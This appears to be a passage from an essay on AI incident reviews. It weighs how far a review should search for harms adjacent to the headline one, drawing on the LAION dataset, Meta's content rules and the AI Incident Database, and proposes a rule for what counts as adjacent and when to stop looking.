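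Publishing the results can also cause harm, because people can use a list of unfixed weaknesses to learn which abuses still work. Thiel had a similar worry about the links LAION deleted. Reviewers could delay publication or leave out the prompts. They should also make clear that listing a harm does not oblige the company to remove it. Some harmful content is lawful for good reasons, and a company that deliberately keeps it can record that decision.

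The hardest problem is deciding how closely a harm must relate to the incident for a review to examine it. A general chatbot can produce thousands of kinds of harmful text, and no review can cover them all. Sidhu and colleagues list a version of this as an open problem, asking how to count incidents when the harm from one model is spread across many people or products.

The AI Incident Database does little to connect an incident with adjacent harms. It groups "variants" under one incident, but a variant must have the same causes, AI system and harms, so an adjacent harm does not qualify. The database also suggests similar incidents based on their wording. For LAION, the suggestions are about bias in images from another company's generator, sexist and racist ads on Google, and Facebook's detection of political ads, and none concerns anything else in LAION's dataset.

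A workable rule would count a harm as adjacent if the evidence that exposed the headline harm also reveals it, or if someone has already reported it in the same product, rulebook or dataset. For Meta, this would include every type of content Reuters found in the rules. For LAION, it would include the medical records and the hateful captions, which researchers had measured before the repair.

The rule would miss harms that nobody has noticed yet, such as the age gaps in facial analysis software, which no audit had measured until 2019. Reviewers could spend a small part of their time looking for such harms. Like the investigators who stopped after about five fixes, they would have to stop somewhere. They should decide when to stop before they see any results, so that the company cannot end the search just before it reaches a harm it would rather not fix.
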